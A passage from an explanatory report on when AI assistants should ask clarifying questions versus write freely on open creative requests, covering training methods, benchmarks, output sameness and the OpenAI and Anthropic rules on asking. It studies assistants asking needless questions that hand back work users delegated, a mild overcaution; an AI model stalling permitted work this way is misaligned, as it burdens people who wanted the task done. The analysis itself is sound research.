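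Some of these questions ask the user to do the work they wanted the AI to do. In one example, the user wants a plan for teaching mathematics to young children, and the trained model asks how to create a flexible framework for the lessons that adapts to the students. The simulated user can answer because it has the hidden procedure. A real teacher might have requested a plan to avoid working this out. The human raters might not have noticed the problem, because the researchers told them to prefer questions that inspire further thought, and the tasks weren't their own.

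Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, also took the user's effort into account. For each reply the assistant might give, their program simulates the next few turns and scores the whole conversation. The score has three parts:

- how well the result matches the user's goal, such as an article the simulated user is trying to write;
- a rating from 0 to 1, by another language model, of how engaging the conversation was;
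- a penalty of up to 1 for the amount of text.

The last part makes long conversations expensive, which neither M R and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues do in their training rewards.

In one study, 201 people wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants: an ordinary small model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or the trained version. Microsoft's research summary, *CollabLLM*, reports that the trained version beat the better of the other two by 0.12 points for document quality and 0.14 for the interaction, on ten-point scales, and saved 129 seconds. The model that was only instructed to ask questions often asked needless ones. One participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

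Participants had to continue for at least eight turns, so nobody could take the first draft and leave, as Ruth would. They had also answered questions about their topic beforehand, which gave them a rough idea of what they wanted. If Ruth asked for a poem, got one and closed the window, the conversation might also get a low engagement rating even though it went perfectly.

The length penalty didn't stop the trained model from asking unnecessary questions. On a test with clear and ambiguous questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training. But it also asked in about 28% of the clear cases, up from 10%.

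### Users who want everything that was deleted

In the deletion recipe, every hidden detail is something the simulated user wants, so every simulated user is like Omar about those details. The chance that the user has delegated one of them, called *d* in the rule for when to ask, is therefore zero. Hahn and colleagues explicitly assume that each user has one specific intent, at least in hindsight, which for a picture is the image the user would like to end up with. That allows for someone like Jill, who may not recognize her intent until later, but not for someone who would be equally happy with a hundred different pictures.

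In the caution sign example, the user might care about only one of the three hidden details, the horse and buggy, and leave the rest to the assistant. One assistant asks about all three details and recovers them. Another asks only about the sign, then chooses storm clouds and no trees. If all details count equally, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.33, even though the second did what this user wanted with a third of the questions.

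The weights don't correct this, because they measure how much a detail changes the picture, not how much anyone cares about it. In the actual task, the detail that the two birds are sitting apart has a weight of 0.6. The person who described the photograph was trying to record everything in it, but hardly anyone who wants a picture of a road sign has a view on how far apart the birds should be.

The scores also measure how closely the assistant's picture matches the reference, not how much the user likes it. The assistant loses marks for every difference, even if the user likes its picture better. This scoring is precise, and it makes sense when someone needs a particular picture. But Ruth's poem has no reference, and rewarding the assistant for approaching one would discourage the unexpected choices she was hoping for.

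M R and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that delegation may involve preferences that change, variation that users can tolerate, and decisions that users explicitly want the assistant to make. Extending their conclusions to such cases, they write, will require more experiments.

These methods do discourage some needless questions. If the assistant asks about a feature that the full description doesn't mention, the simulated user says it has no preference, and the assistant has used one of its limited turns. It then recovers less of the description than in its other attempts at the same request, so the training makes that question less likely. The lost turn matters more when the user is impatient, because the assistant may not get another. In a check on the trained assistants, 15% to 17% of the simulated user's answers were still "no preference", so such questions remain fairly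 common.

But a needless question hurts the assistant only when it takes the place of a useful one. If one answer reveals two hidden details, as 20% to 31% of answers did in the same check, the assistant can ask a needless question without penalty. Every training request also has at least one hidden detail, so the assistant never practices on a request where it should ask nothing. And "no preference" means only that the user's description didn't cover the question. The simulated user doesn't mind being asked or lose a surprise because of it. Budgets and patience limits therefore teach an assistant which question to ask first, which is useful with Omar, but not when to avoid asking Ruth anything.

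The length penalty used by Wu and colleagues comes closer, since it accounts for the effort of reading and typing. But it grows with the amount of text, so it barely penalizes a five-word question that spoils the surprise and heavily penalizes a long poem.

### Benchmarks that count needless questions

Some recent benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, penalize unnecessary questions. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing delegation. Its simulated user has a short list of preferences, and any reasonable choice is acceptable for everything else. If the assistant asks about something that isn't on the list, the user replies "Please proceed with your best judgment". The benchmark counts wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. The penalty for an irrelevant question is smaller early in the conversation,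 when the assistant has more reason to be unsure, and larger after it has learned most of what matters.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4 with no special instructions, with instructions to ask whenever a request was ambiguous, and with instructions they had refined using examples of its mistakes. The table shows the results for ambiguous factual questions.

| | No special instructions | Told to ask | Refined instructions |
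|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions per conversation | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions per conversation | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Penalty for irrelevant questions | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Conversations with none of these problems | 32% | 25% | 39% |
| Correct answers | 63% | 60% | 65% |

An instruction to ask clarifying questions cut the model's wrong assumptions by about two thirds, but it made the conversations more than twice as long and didn't improve the answers. On this test, a general instruction to clarify was worse than no instruction. The refined instructions produced more trouble-free conversations, both on this test and on the benchmark's database query and chart tasks.

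None of these tasks is creative, and every simulated user has at least one preference that the assistant must satisfy. The definition allows for someone like Ruth, whose list of preferences about subject and form is empty. But the penalty for irrelevant questions would have to change, because its formula divides by the number of preferences, which would be zero for her.

Two other benchmarks define a needless question more narrowly. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports how often a model asks an unnecessary question after it has resolved everything on its list. It also measures how often models directly answer the clear tasks in a set of clear and vague ones. *LHAW* (2026), which covers long tasks for AI agents, flags repeated questions, questions whose answers are already in the task, and agents that ask at least three questions and improve too little as a result. This last check is the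 most relevant to creative work, because it considers whether the questions helped. The other checks in *LHAW* would not flag "What should the poem be about?" the first time an agent asked it, since Ruth's request doesn't contain the answer.

### What a test with real delegation would need

A test of delegation would need to record, for each feature of a work, whether the user has a preference, hasn't formed one yet, or wants the assistant to choose. People who want the work for their own reasons could provide these labels before they see anything, as in the experiment proposed for clarifying questions. The test should include some people who delegate every feature that matters, so that the right number of questions is sometimes zero.

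The score should then treat the features differently. Suppose it counts recovery only for actual wishes, subtracts 0.1 for each question, and another 0.1 if the question concerns a delegated choice. These penalties are invented values for *c* and *s* in the rule for when to ask. The assistant that asked about the sign, the sky and the tree now gets 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5. The one that asked only about the sign gets 0.9 and now ranks higher, whereas under recovered utility it ranked lower.

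This score still doesn't reflect how well the second assistant chooses, so a dull grey sky would score the same as a dramatic one. To measure the quality of its choices, people, preferably those who made the requests, would have to judge the finished works without a reference to compare them with.

Results also depend on how many simulated users delegate. An assistant that always asks may look excellent if few do, and one that never asks may score highest if most do, so researchers should report results for several values of *d*. They should also include cues such as "surprise me" in the simulated requests, since a good assistant would ask less when it sees them.

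Simulated users could supply some of this cheaply, but language models are poor at playing a user who has no preference. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models play people with different attitudes, such as a taste for risk or for safety, and choose between everyday options, such as a bright orange phone case and a dull grey one. When the researchers told a model that the person had a definite color preference, changing the person's attitude to risk hardly affected the choice of color. When they told it that the person had no preference, changing that attitude noticeably shifted choices of this kind in 38% to 76% of the test situations, depending on the model. This happened even when models correctly reported that the person had no preference.

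A simulated Ruth might therefore say "you decide" and then mark down a quiet poem because the model is also playing her as adventurous. Ren and colleagues tested choices between two options, so the size of the effect on judgments of poems is unknown. But the result suggests that simulated users can stand in for people like Omar, because models follow stated preferences well, and that real people should judge the choices users have delegated. Kim and colleagues' model of gradual discovery could supply simulated users like Jill.

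## Telling a wide-open request from an unclear one, and what models then choose

Outside a test, nobody tells the assistant which choices the user has left to it. But researchers can measure how uncertain a model is about a request by having it answer the same request repeatedly. If ten answers have little in common, the request probably left a lot open. Some researchers have proposed using this variation to predict when an assistant should ask a question. The variation is a fair measure of how open a request is, but openness alone is a bad reason to ask questions when the user wants a poem.

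### Measuring how open a request is

*Generation Space Size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's generation space as the set of answers with different meanings that the model considers for a request, and generation space size as the number of answers in that set. Each request also has an ideal space, which contains every correct answer. "What is the fastest land animal?" has one correct answer, while "Please write a poem" has infinitely many. A model whose space is too small for a creative request writes poems that all resemble each other, and one whose space is too large for a factual question gives some false answers. Yu and colleagues treat both faults as a mismatch between the size of the model's space and the size of the ideal space.

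Nobody can count all the good poems a request could produce, so the benchmark GSSBench only requires knowing which of two requests has more good answers. It contains 9,300 such pairs, built in six ways.

| How the pair differs | Pairs | Smaller space | Larger space |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request excludes the other | 500 | "Generate a poem about the moon" | Anything except a poem about the moon |
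| Factual questions with one or many answers | 500 | "What is the fastest land animal?" | "Name a land animal" |
| Length of a list to choose from | 500 | Choose from two colors | Choose from six colors |
| Added details | 1,800 | "Write an email about job opportunities" | "Write an email" |
| Options joined by "or" | 3,000 | An idea for breakfast | An idea for breakfast or lunch |
| Combined requirements | 3,000 | A poem in rhyming couplets, at most eight lines long | "Please write a poem" |

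A measure gets a pair right if it gives the higher score to the request with the larger space, so guessing gets half of them right. Yu and colleagues tried eight measures on five small models. The best two were versions of EigenScore, which other researchers had devised to detect false answers. One version works like this:

1. The model answers the request several times. Yu and colleagues used ten answers.
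2. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers by averaging the model's internal representation of its words.
3. It subtracts the average of all the lists from each one, which leaves only the differences between the answers.
4. It combines these differences into a single score.

For one layer of the model, the score is

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(G + \alpha I)$$

Here *K* is the number of answers. *G* is a table that compares each pair of answers by multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the results. *I* is the identity matrix, and α is a small constant that keeps the logarithm defined. The determinant, det, is larger when the answers differ more and in more ways. The full score averages *E* over several layers. The other version takes its lists of numbers from a separate model that reads only the text of the answers.

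Suppose α is 0.001 and there are only two answers, each represented by a single number. After step 3, the numbers are 1 and −1. The determinant is about 0.002, and *E* is about −3.1. If the answers were closer together, at 0.1 and −0.1, *E* would fall to about −5.4, so a higher *E* means more varied answers.

The highest accuracy was 74.7%, for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, with the version that uses only the text. Llama-8B-Instruct reached 72.4% with the version that uses internal representations. For Qwen3-8B, no measure exceeded 61.3%. A low figure could mean either that the measure is poor or that the model's answers really are too similar. If a model writes nearly the same poem whatever the request, even a perfect measure of how much its answers vary will fail the test.

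### What the labels in RIFTS record

Yu and colleagues then tested whether the measures could identify messages that need clarification. They used RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages drawn from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark.

Shaikh and colleagues had a language model label what users did after each reply. Some built on the answer, for example by asking for a longer story. Others corrected the assistant or repeated the request, and others tried to clear up a possible misunderstanding. The rest did none of these. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the user's next move without seeing the assistant's reply, using only the user's message. This is hard, and the model scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.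 For each of the four categories, they took the correctly predicted messages with the most confident predictions and removed unsuitable ones.

A RIFTS label therefore records what the user was likely to do next. Nobody asked the users whether they would have welcomed a question. Jill might well reply that a poem is too solemn, but she couldn't have said so before reading it. Omar might ask for a sonnet after seeing his poem, and if that correction takes him five seconds, he might still prefer it to answering questions first.

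Shaikh and colleagues give a reason to worry about leaving corrections to users. In WildChat, 12% of users' first messages showed signs of trouble, such as rewording an earlier request. After one such message, the next had a 30% chance of showing trouble too. An early question might prevent some of these repeated corrections, but some requests are difficult and would need several corrections even if the assistant had asked.

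The benchmark also doesn't reward a clarifying question for every open request. Its requests for a technical blog name of at most five characters and for a marketing agency heading are both in the category where users tend to build on the answer, and there it rewards a follow-up question. To improve a model's behavior on such messages, Shaikh and colleagues told it to answer first and then add the follow-up, which makes the follow-up a closing offer.

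The tested models, from 2024 and early 2025, met the benchmark's standard only 23% of the time. They met it on 96% of the messages that called for no question, but on about 2% of the rest.

Yu and colleagues merged the four categories into two, with 871 messages that needed clarification and 869 that didn't. The text-only version of EigenScore was significantly higher on average for the first group in all five models, but this difference is little help in classifying a single message. When they used scores from Llama-8B-Instruct to sort messages into the two groups, the best measure was right 56.5% of the time. GPT-4o, given instructions and examples, was right 55.9% of the time. With so many messages, even a small difference is statistically significant, and for the version of EigenScore that sorted best, the averages were only about a quarter of a standard deviation apart.

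### How often models ask

Yu and colleagues collected ten replies to each of the 871 messages and used GPT-4o to check whether any of the ten contained a clarifying question. At least one reply did for 124 messages (14%) with Llama-8B-Instruct and for 382 (44%) with Qwen3-8B. Because one question in ten replies was enough for a message to count, the share of individual replies with a question could be as low as 1.4% for Llama and 4.4% for Qwen. Shaikh and colleagues counted single replies and found that a Llama model of the same size produced a clarifying question for about 1% of such messages.

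These are small models, and much better ones have come out since. Two newer studies show how much the rate depends on the model and the task. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models often recognized that a factual question was ambiguous but rarely asked about it. Claude models asked most often, on up to about 5% of ambiguous questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gave AI agents long workplace tasks. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Despite asking more, GPT-5.2 completed fewer tasks than Claude (3% of sessions against 11%), though the models differ in many other ways. Neither study included creative requests, so these rates don't show how often a current assistant would question Ruth about her poem.

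### When openness looks like a fault

When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o count clarifying questions, they gave it an example in which the user types "Generate a poem." and the assistant asks what kind of poem it should generate. The example only shows what a clarifying question looks like, and they don't claim that it is a good one to ask. But they do treat a failure to ask about ambiguous messages as a mismatch in generation space size, and they take a large space as a sign of ambiguity. GSSBench gives "Please write a poem" as an example of a request that should have a large space. The same high score for size can therefore be a reason to write freely or to ask.

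A better measure wouldn't solve this, because Ruth and Omar can both type "Generate a poem," and any score based only on the message will be the same for both.

EigenScore doesn't separate open requests from unclear ones well. "Say something out of pocket", which is slang for saying something outrageous, and "What's the versions?" both have high scores, at −1.90 and −2.04, and RIFTS labels both as ambiguous. The first has one natural reading and many good answers, while the second can't be answered well until the user says what the versions are of. RIFTS also labels "Is water wet?", with an instruction to answer briefly, as ambiguous, because the answer depends on what "wet" means. But its score is among the lowest, at −2.76, presumably because the model keeps giving the same answer.

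An assistant could do better by checking whether the possible answers can all be good. Ten outrageous remarks can all be good replies to the first message, but ten guesses about which software the user means can't all be right, so the assistant should ask in that case. This check would stop it from treating Ruth's request as unclear. It wouldn't reveal that Omar needs a sonnet, since ten poems can all look like good replies.

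The distinction matters because many requests leave something out, and an assistant that asked about each one would interrupt people constantly. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish underspecified queries from complete ones that have endless possible answers. They had GPT-4o classify 500 real questions from WildChat, and it labelled more than 75% as underspecified. The sample included only messages ending in a question mark, so it probably left out most requests for poems, which people usually phrase as instructions.

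### What models write when nobody chooses for them

If the assistant rightly doesn't question Ruth, the result depends on how well it chooses. Most research on models' choices measures how similar they are. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on variety in models' output, describes variety as the aim in creative writing and brainstorming, except in some cases where personalization calls for more sameness.

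*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) is the largest study of poems. Matthews and Hamilton combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had models write the requests, so that the results wouldn't depend on one wording. Sixteen models with downloadable weights then wrote about 1.1 million poems. The word "light" appeared in more than 40% of every model's poems, and in 65% of those by the smallest Ministral model. Other habits were mostly limited to one model family. Between 26% and 53% of poems by Gemma models contained "plea", compared with at most 2% by any other model. The Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

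Rhymes were repetitive too. Matthews and Hamilton found that the most common 1% of each model's rhyming pairs accounted for between 31% and 50% of its rhyming, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. Part of this gap may be due to the size of the collections. The human collection has only 1,442 poems, against roughly 70,000 for each model, and a larger collection contains more different rhymes, so its top 1% includes more pairs. The comparison is also demanding because the human poems are by published poets.

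The models could produce other rhymes. Even the one with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words within two lines of each other. Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy because they have a wide vocabulary and use little of it.

These poems came from models released in 2024 and 2025, but *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found similar behavior in much newer ones. Parikh sent 96 requests for a single word to 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and repeated each request eight times. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked simply to pick a word.

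Parikh also compared the models with people in 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. The two tasks differed, because the people were American students around 2004 who had listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only their first answers. Choosing one word is also much simpler than writing a poem, but the task involves little besides the choice left to the model, and exact words are easy to compare.

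### A dispute about metaphors

Comparing longer texts is harder, as a dispute over a well-known study shows. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models, each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, produced just two main groups of answers, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 models. It confirmed that the answers were very concentrated, but not that there were two groups. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, but the weaver appeared in only 13.6%, behind a sculptor (18.4%) and a pickpocket (16.4%), and many rarer ideas also appeared. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve subjects tested.

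They also criticized how the original study measured sameness. It scored the similarity of each pair of responses and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. It compared these with responses to unrelated requests, which typically score about 0.11. But two responses to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% score above 0.8. In one of the original study's tests, about 61% of pairs of responses to the same request scored above 0.8. The models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggested.

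Neither study collected usable human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they too might choose the river more than any other image.

In 132 of the 750 responses, some models offered several metaphors, although the request was for one. That might suit Jill, but Ruth would have to make the choice she had left to the assistant.

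### Does sameness matter to one reader?

Ruth isn't directly harmed if a thousand strangers get poems similar to hers. The similarity matters more if she asks again next week and the new poem also begins in a hush, or if she has read enough AI poetry to predict the rhymes. Omar has a more immediate problem if a colleague brings a similar poem from another assistant to the same retirement party. Sameness also suggests the assistant isn't using much judgment. If it writes about twilight for nearly everyone, Ruth gets a default when she had hoped it would choose something for her.

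A model can choose differently from other models and still give all its users the same answer. In Parikh's test, Claude Fable 5 avoided the most common answers for cheese and fruit, but it named gouda and mango in all eight attempts.

### Ways to widen the range

The simplest remedy is to ask for originality, which helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling images. In another, they told it to consider what most models would write and then do something else. Among responses whose main idea the researchers could classify, these two rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

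Parikh found a likely reason. When 44 models were asked to name any fruit, they gave four different answers. "Apple" was the most common, and 77% of the other responses were "mango". When the models were asked for an unusual fruit, they gave 12 different answers, but 44% of their responses were "durian". An assistant that rejects its first idea may therefore still choose the same alternative as other models.

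Models choose a wider range of people when users request several responses at once or keep requesting someone different. Kirsten and colleagues requested stories, poems and other short texts about well-known people in six professions. In ten separate attempts at the same request, models named between 1.9 and 4 different people on average. One model chose Stephen Hawking for all 100 of its articles about a physicist. When the researchers kept requesting someone different, the median gain across 36 requests was over 80 names. Requesting ten responses at once produced a gain of 51 names.

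In that study, raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often, changed the prose but not the person. Yu and colleagues found that a high temperature made the wording more varied but somewhat lowered quality. They also trained a model for variety on creative requests. They measured how unusual each response in a set was by calculating how much the set's EigenScore would drop without it. The training then favored unusual responses among the good ones over typical responses among the poor ones. In the table, variety measures differences in wording, and quality is another model's rating.

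| Method | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model at normal temperature | 0.184 | 0.114 |
| Original model at high temperature | 0.349 | 0.084 |
| Ordinary training on preferred responses | 0.184 | 0.126 |
| Training that also favors variety | 0.320 | 0.114 |

The training for variety provided most of the benefit of a high temperature without reducing quality below the original model's, but it lost the quality gain from ordinary training. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusts a model's weights directly and has smaller effects. On two creativity tests, it reduced repetition within a model by 2.4% and 5.5%, and similarity between models by 3.3% and 6.3%.

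Developers may have to change an early stage of training to get more variety. Parikh examined versions of open models saved during their development. The models shifted most toward common answers during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on examples of good replies. In one model, the share of answers that matched the most common choice rose from 23% to 54% at that stage and then barely changed. But the model already tended to rank those answers first before fine-tuning, so this stage seems to have strengthened an existing preference.

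### Who should supply the variety?

An assistant could also get variety by asking its users. In 14 of Parikh's categories, people's answers were as varied as if they had chosen evenly among 8.9 options. The figure for models, with one vote each, was 2.2. If assistants always asked what a poem should be about, their poems would probably cover more subjects overall, but users would have to come up with the subjects. Omar might be happy to, since he already knows about his friend. Ruth would have to think of one, and her first idea might be no fresher than the assistant's, since 31% of the people also said "oak".

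Her answer also wouldn't fix much else about the poem. Every request in Matthews and Hamilton's study named a subject, and most named a form, so the models already had the answers to the obvious clarifying questions. They still wrote about light. Given the same request for a haiku about incarceration, one model began "Cold stone walls confine" and another "Cold steel walls confine". Matthews and Hamilton advise people who want original work to ask for it explicitly and to constrain their requests. That may be sensible given how models behave, but Ruth would have to make up for the assistant's habits.

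The assistant could do this work itself by listing thirty subjects, setting aside the obvious ones and trying out a few openings before writing, without showing Ruth any of it. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that companies can add instructions to a request behind the scenes, so users don't have to write them. This would take more computing and perhaps a few more seconds, but Ruth could still be surprised by the result.

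None of these studies tested whether readers preferred the resulting poems. Matthews and Hamilton make no claims about quality, and Schaeffer and colleagues didn't establish whether their rewordings made the metaphors better or worse. A program could easily produce variety by drawing a subject from the list at random, but that would only be picking, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, and Ruth wanted the assistant to choose. To choose, it has to reject weak ideas and keep one for a reason, even if the reason is only that the herons led to a better last line.

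## What AI companies tell their models to do

AI companies write instructions for their models about when to ask a user questions and when to start working. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish theirs. OpenAI's Model Spec is a long description of how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI trains and tests models against it. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its assistant, Claude, which are the instructions Claude receives at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* covers Claude's website and apps, but not software that other developers build on the model.

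If Ruth asks for a poem in the Claude app, Anthropic's wording is in the model's prompt, whereas the result in ChatGPT depends more on how well OpenAI has trained the model to follow the rule.

### How OpenAI's rule changed

In the first draft of the Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI (2024) tied clarifying questions to a setting called "interactive", which was on by default and meant for real-time conversations with a person. When it was on, the assistant should ask instead of guessing if a request was "markedly unclear". A developer could turn it off if a program was going to use the output, and the assistant should then do the task without questions, even if the request was somewhat ambiguous. OpenAI also encouraged the assistant to end by asking whether the user wanted more detail, but only in interactive settings.

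The setting records whether somebody is there to answer, not whether they want to. Ruth is holding her phone and could reply within seconds. To avoid being asked a question, she would have had to rely on the words "markedly unclear", since her request is open but easy to understand.

OpenAI (2025) set out a fuller rule in the October 27, 2025 version. The assistant rarely knows everything about what a user wants, so it should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. It can ask, state its assumptions, make an informed guess, say what information would improve the result, or combine these. Before asking, it should try to find the missing information in the conversation or in sources such as files and web searches.

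OpenAI also told the assistant that by default it "typically should take a stab at fulfilling the request" and then mention what else would help. This default doesn't apply when the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious, or when the task is too ambiguous or difficult to attempt with the information available. Trivial questions may waste the user's time, so it may be better for the assistant to state an assumption that the user can correct. Where possible, the assistant should ask its question and start work at the same time.

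This states part of the rule for open creative requests in words. It weighs a likely miss against the burden of a question, but it includes nothing like *d* or *s*, the two quantities that represent users like Ruth. Someone applying it to Ruth would probably still reach the right answer, because a disappointing poem does so little harm.

OpenAI's examples help show when the assistant should guess and when it should ask. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and add that the user can say if they meant another Rochester. OpenAI counts it as a violation to ask whether they meant New York or Minnesota. But if a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, the assistant should ask which team they mean, unless it remembers that they support the San Francisco Giants. Both requests are ambiguous, so the difference is probably that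 the assistant can make a good guess about which Rochester the user means but not about which team.

In another example, a developer asks for some code in a different programming language and wants only code in return. The assistant can't discuss its assumptions outside the code, so it notes in a code comment which environment it assumed the program is for. It could do the same with a poem by adding "for a retirement party" under the title, so that Omar can see what occasion it assumed.

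### The Valentine's card

In one example in the 2025 rule, a user wants help with a Valentine's Day card for their husband. In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant asks whether the card should be romantic, funny or a mix, and whether the user would like to mention any memories or qualities of his. In the reply it counts as a violation, the assistant immediately writes a card, which begins with a placeholder for the husband's name. The rest, about love as a guiding light and gratitude for shared laughter, could apply to almost any marriage. OpenAI objects that a completely generic card "would not really advance the conversation".

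This conflicts somewhat with the default of attempting the task. A few lines of greeting are easy to redo, which is why drafting the card seemed better than asking first. But OpenAI objects that a draft calling the husband a guiding light gives the user nothing, not even something to disagree with, however easy it is to redo. A card that teased him about his snoring might at least prompt the user to reply that he doesn't snore but does sing in the car.

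The example also makes an uneven comparison between good questions and a bad card. OpenAI doesn't show a third reply, in which the assistant writes two short cards in different tones and asks for a memory to add to whichever one the user likes. That reply would follow OpenAI's own advice to ask and start work at the same time. The example is reasonable guidance against sending boilerplate, but it's weak support for asking first when the assistant could write something better.

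The assistant could choose the tone itself and say so, which is how OpenAI suggests handling trivial questions, but only the user has the memories. A better version of the approved reply might therefore ask only about the husband.

The wording of the request also matters. The user asks for help writing a card, which suggests they expect to contribute something, whereas Ruth asks the assistant to write her a poem. An assistant shouldn't rely on this difference, because people don't always choose their words carefully, but it is some evidence, and someone who treated every creative request like the card would miss it.

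Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI approves of writing before asking for details. A user writing a satirical article about the economy asks the assistant to make up some official statistics. The assistant invents figures for unemployment and inflation, then offers to come up with more relevant ones if the user describes the article. OpenAI included this example to show that fiction isn't lying, so it may not have been thinking about clarifying questions. Still, the assistant does what Ruth would want, and its closing offer lets someone like Omar add details. The task is easier to start without asking than a card for a husband, though, because it doesn't require private facts.

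### What the 2026 revision adds

OpenAI revised the Model Spec several times after October 2025, and the largest revision came a year later. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated October 29, 2026, announces a version organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The card example and the rule around it come from the 2025 version, so they are best read as OpenAI's policy at that time.

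According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to understand what people want and value, and to use judgment when that understanding is incomplete. For example, a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it states these assumptions and lets the person correct them.

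In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. By this account, a model facing an ambiguous question should cover all the possibilities if it can, and seek clarification as needed. If a user asks about "the Giants", the model can cover all three teams the name could mean. It can't cover every poem a user might want, but it could offer two or three short ones.

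The new version also includes a warning about models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. A model can help people reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. In Jill's case, the assistant may suspect from her reactions that she will end up with something plain and unrhymed. It can show her a poem like that, but it shouldn't tell her that this is what she wanted all along. The warning has less force in Ruth's case, because she left the subject open and the assistant makes no claim about her hidden wishes when it picks herons.

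A model can also avoid questions by remembering what the user has told it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several of OpenAI's examples. In one, a user who wants a marketing plan has already mentioned the three restaurants in their group, so the model should use the names without asking again. In another, a user has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate fondant, the model should check with them first, but it should order cupcakes for their child's class without asking, because those aren't an impulse purchase.

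One of these examples is a small piece of creative writing, a birthday invitation for the user's friend Leo, who has recently stopped drinking. The model writes an invitation to ramen and mini-golf, using the private fact to choose the content without revealing it to the guests. An assistant writing Omar's retirement poem would need the same tact if it knew that the friend was leaving work because of an illness. It could tell Omar that it had avoided the subject of health, but it should not mention this in the poem.

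OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae, the company reasoned that the right style varies with language, culture and the individual, and that a user's comments and context are the evidence for what they prefer. This helps when the user has a history, but the model also has to pick a style for a new user who types four words and provides almost no such evidence.

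thezvi's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The 2025 examples are open to a similar complaint. OpenAI could have paired the Valentine's card with a bare request for a poem and explained why they call for different treatment.

### Anthropic's instruction to make an attempt

The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 16, 2026, says that when a request leaves minor details unspecified, the person typically wants a reasonable attempt now, "not to be interviewed first". It tells Claude to ask upfront only if the request is "genuinely unanswerable" without the missing information, as when someone refers to an attachment that isn't there. If a tool could supply the information, Claude should use it before asking the person.

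The two sentences about asking differ in scope. The one about what people want concerns minor details, and the subject of a poem is hardly minor. The one about when to ask is much broader. It covers Ruth's request, because anyone can write a poem without being told what it should be about. It would also cover Omar's if he explained that the poem was for a friend's retirement. Claude could write about well-earned rest without knowing anything about the friend, so the request isn't unanswerable. The test is whether Claude can produce an answer, and for creative work it nearly always can. OpenAI's card example depends instead on whether the answer would be any good.

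The evidence for Anthropic's claim about what people typically want is mixed. The Minecraft builders' habit of acting first fits the claim, but most of Tix's participants were willing to answer questions. Those participants were mostly writing practical documents, so their willingness doesn't refute the claim, though it does suggest that the claim is much truer of some users than others.

Another line in the same prompt instructs Claude to do its best with a query, even an ambiguous one, before asking for clarification, and to avoid asking more than one question per reply. This suits Jill fairly well, since she gets a poem to react to and then perhaps a single question about it. The approved reply to OpenAI's card request would break both parts of the instruction because it contains three questions and no card.

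Anthropic also tells Claude to see a task through to a complete answer once it has started. Its examples are searches and questions with several parts, where stopping halfway is annoying. Applied to a long story, though, the instruction would discourage Claude from writing an opening paragraph and checking it with the user, which is one of the easier ways to handle uncertainty. The instruction is right for Ruth, who wants the whole thing.

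Anthropic updates these prompts periodically, so this wording belongs to one model at one time.

### A poem, a card and a logo

The table applies OpenAI's rule of October 2025 and Anthropic's prompt of April 2026 to three requests. Only OpenAI's answer on the card comes directly from a company's example, and the others are interpretations of the rules.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
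| "Write me a poem" | Write one, then mention what would help to improve it | Write one |
| A Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and about him first | Write one with a gap for his name, then ask one question at most |
| A logo for a bicycle shop | Look for the shop's name, then draw a first version | Look for the shop's name, then draw a first version |

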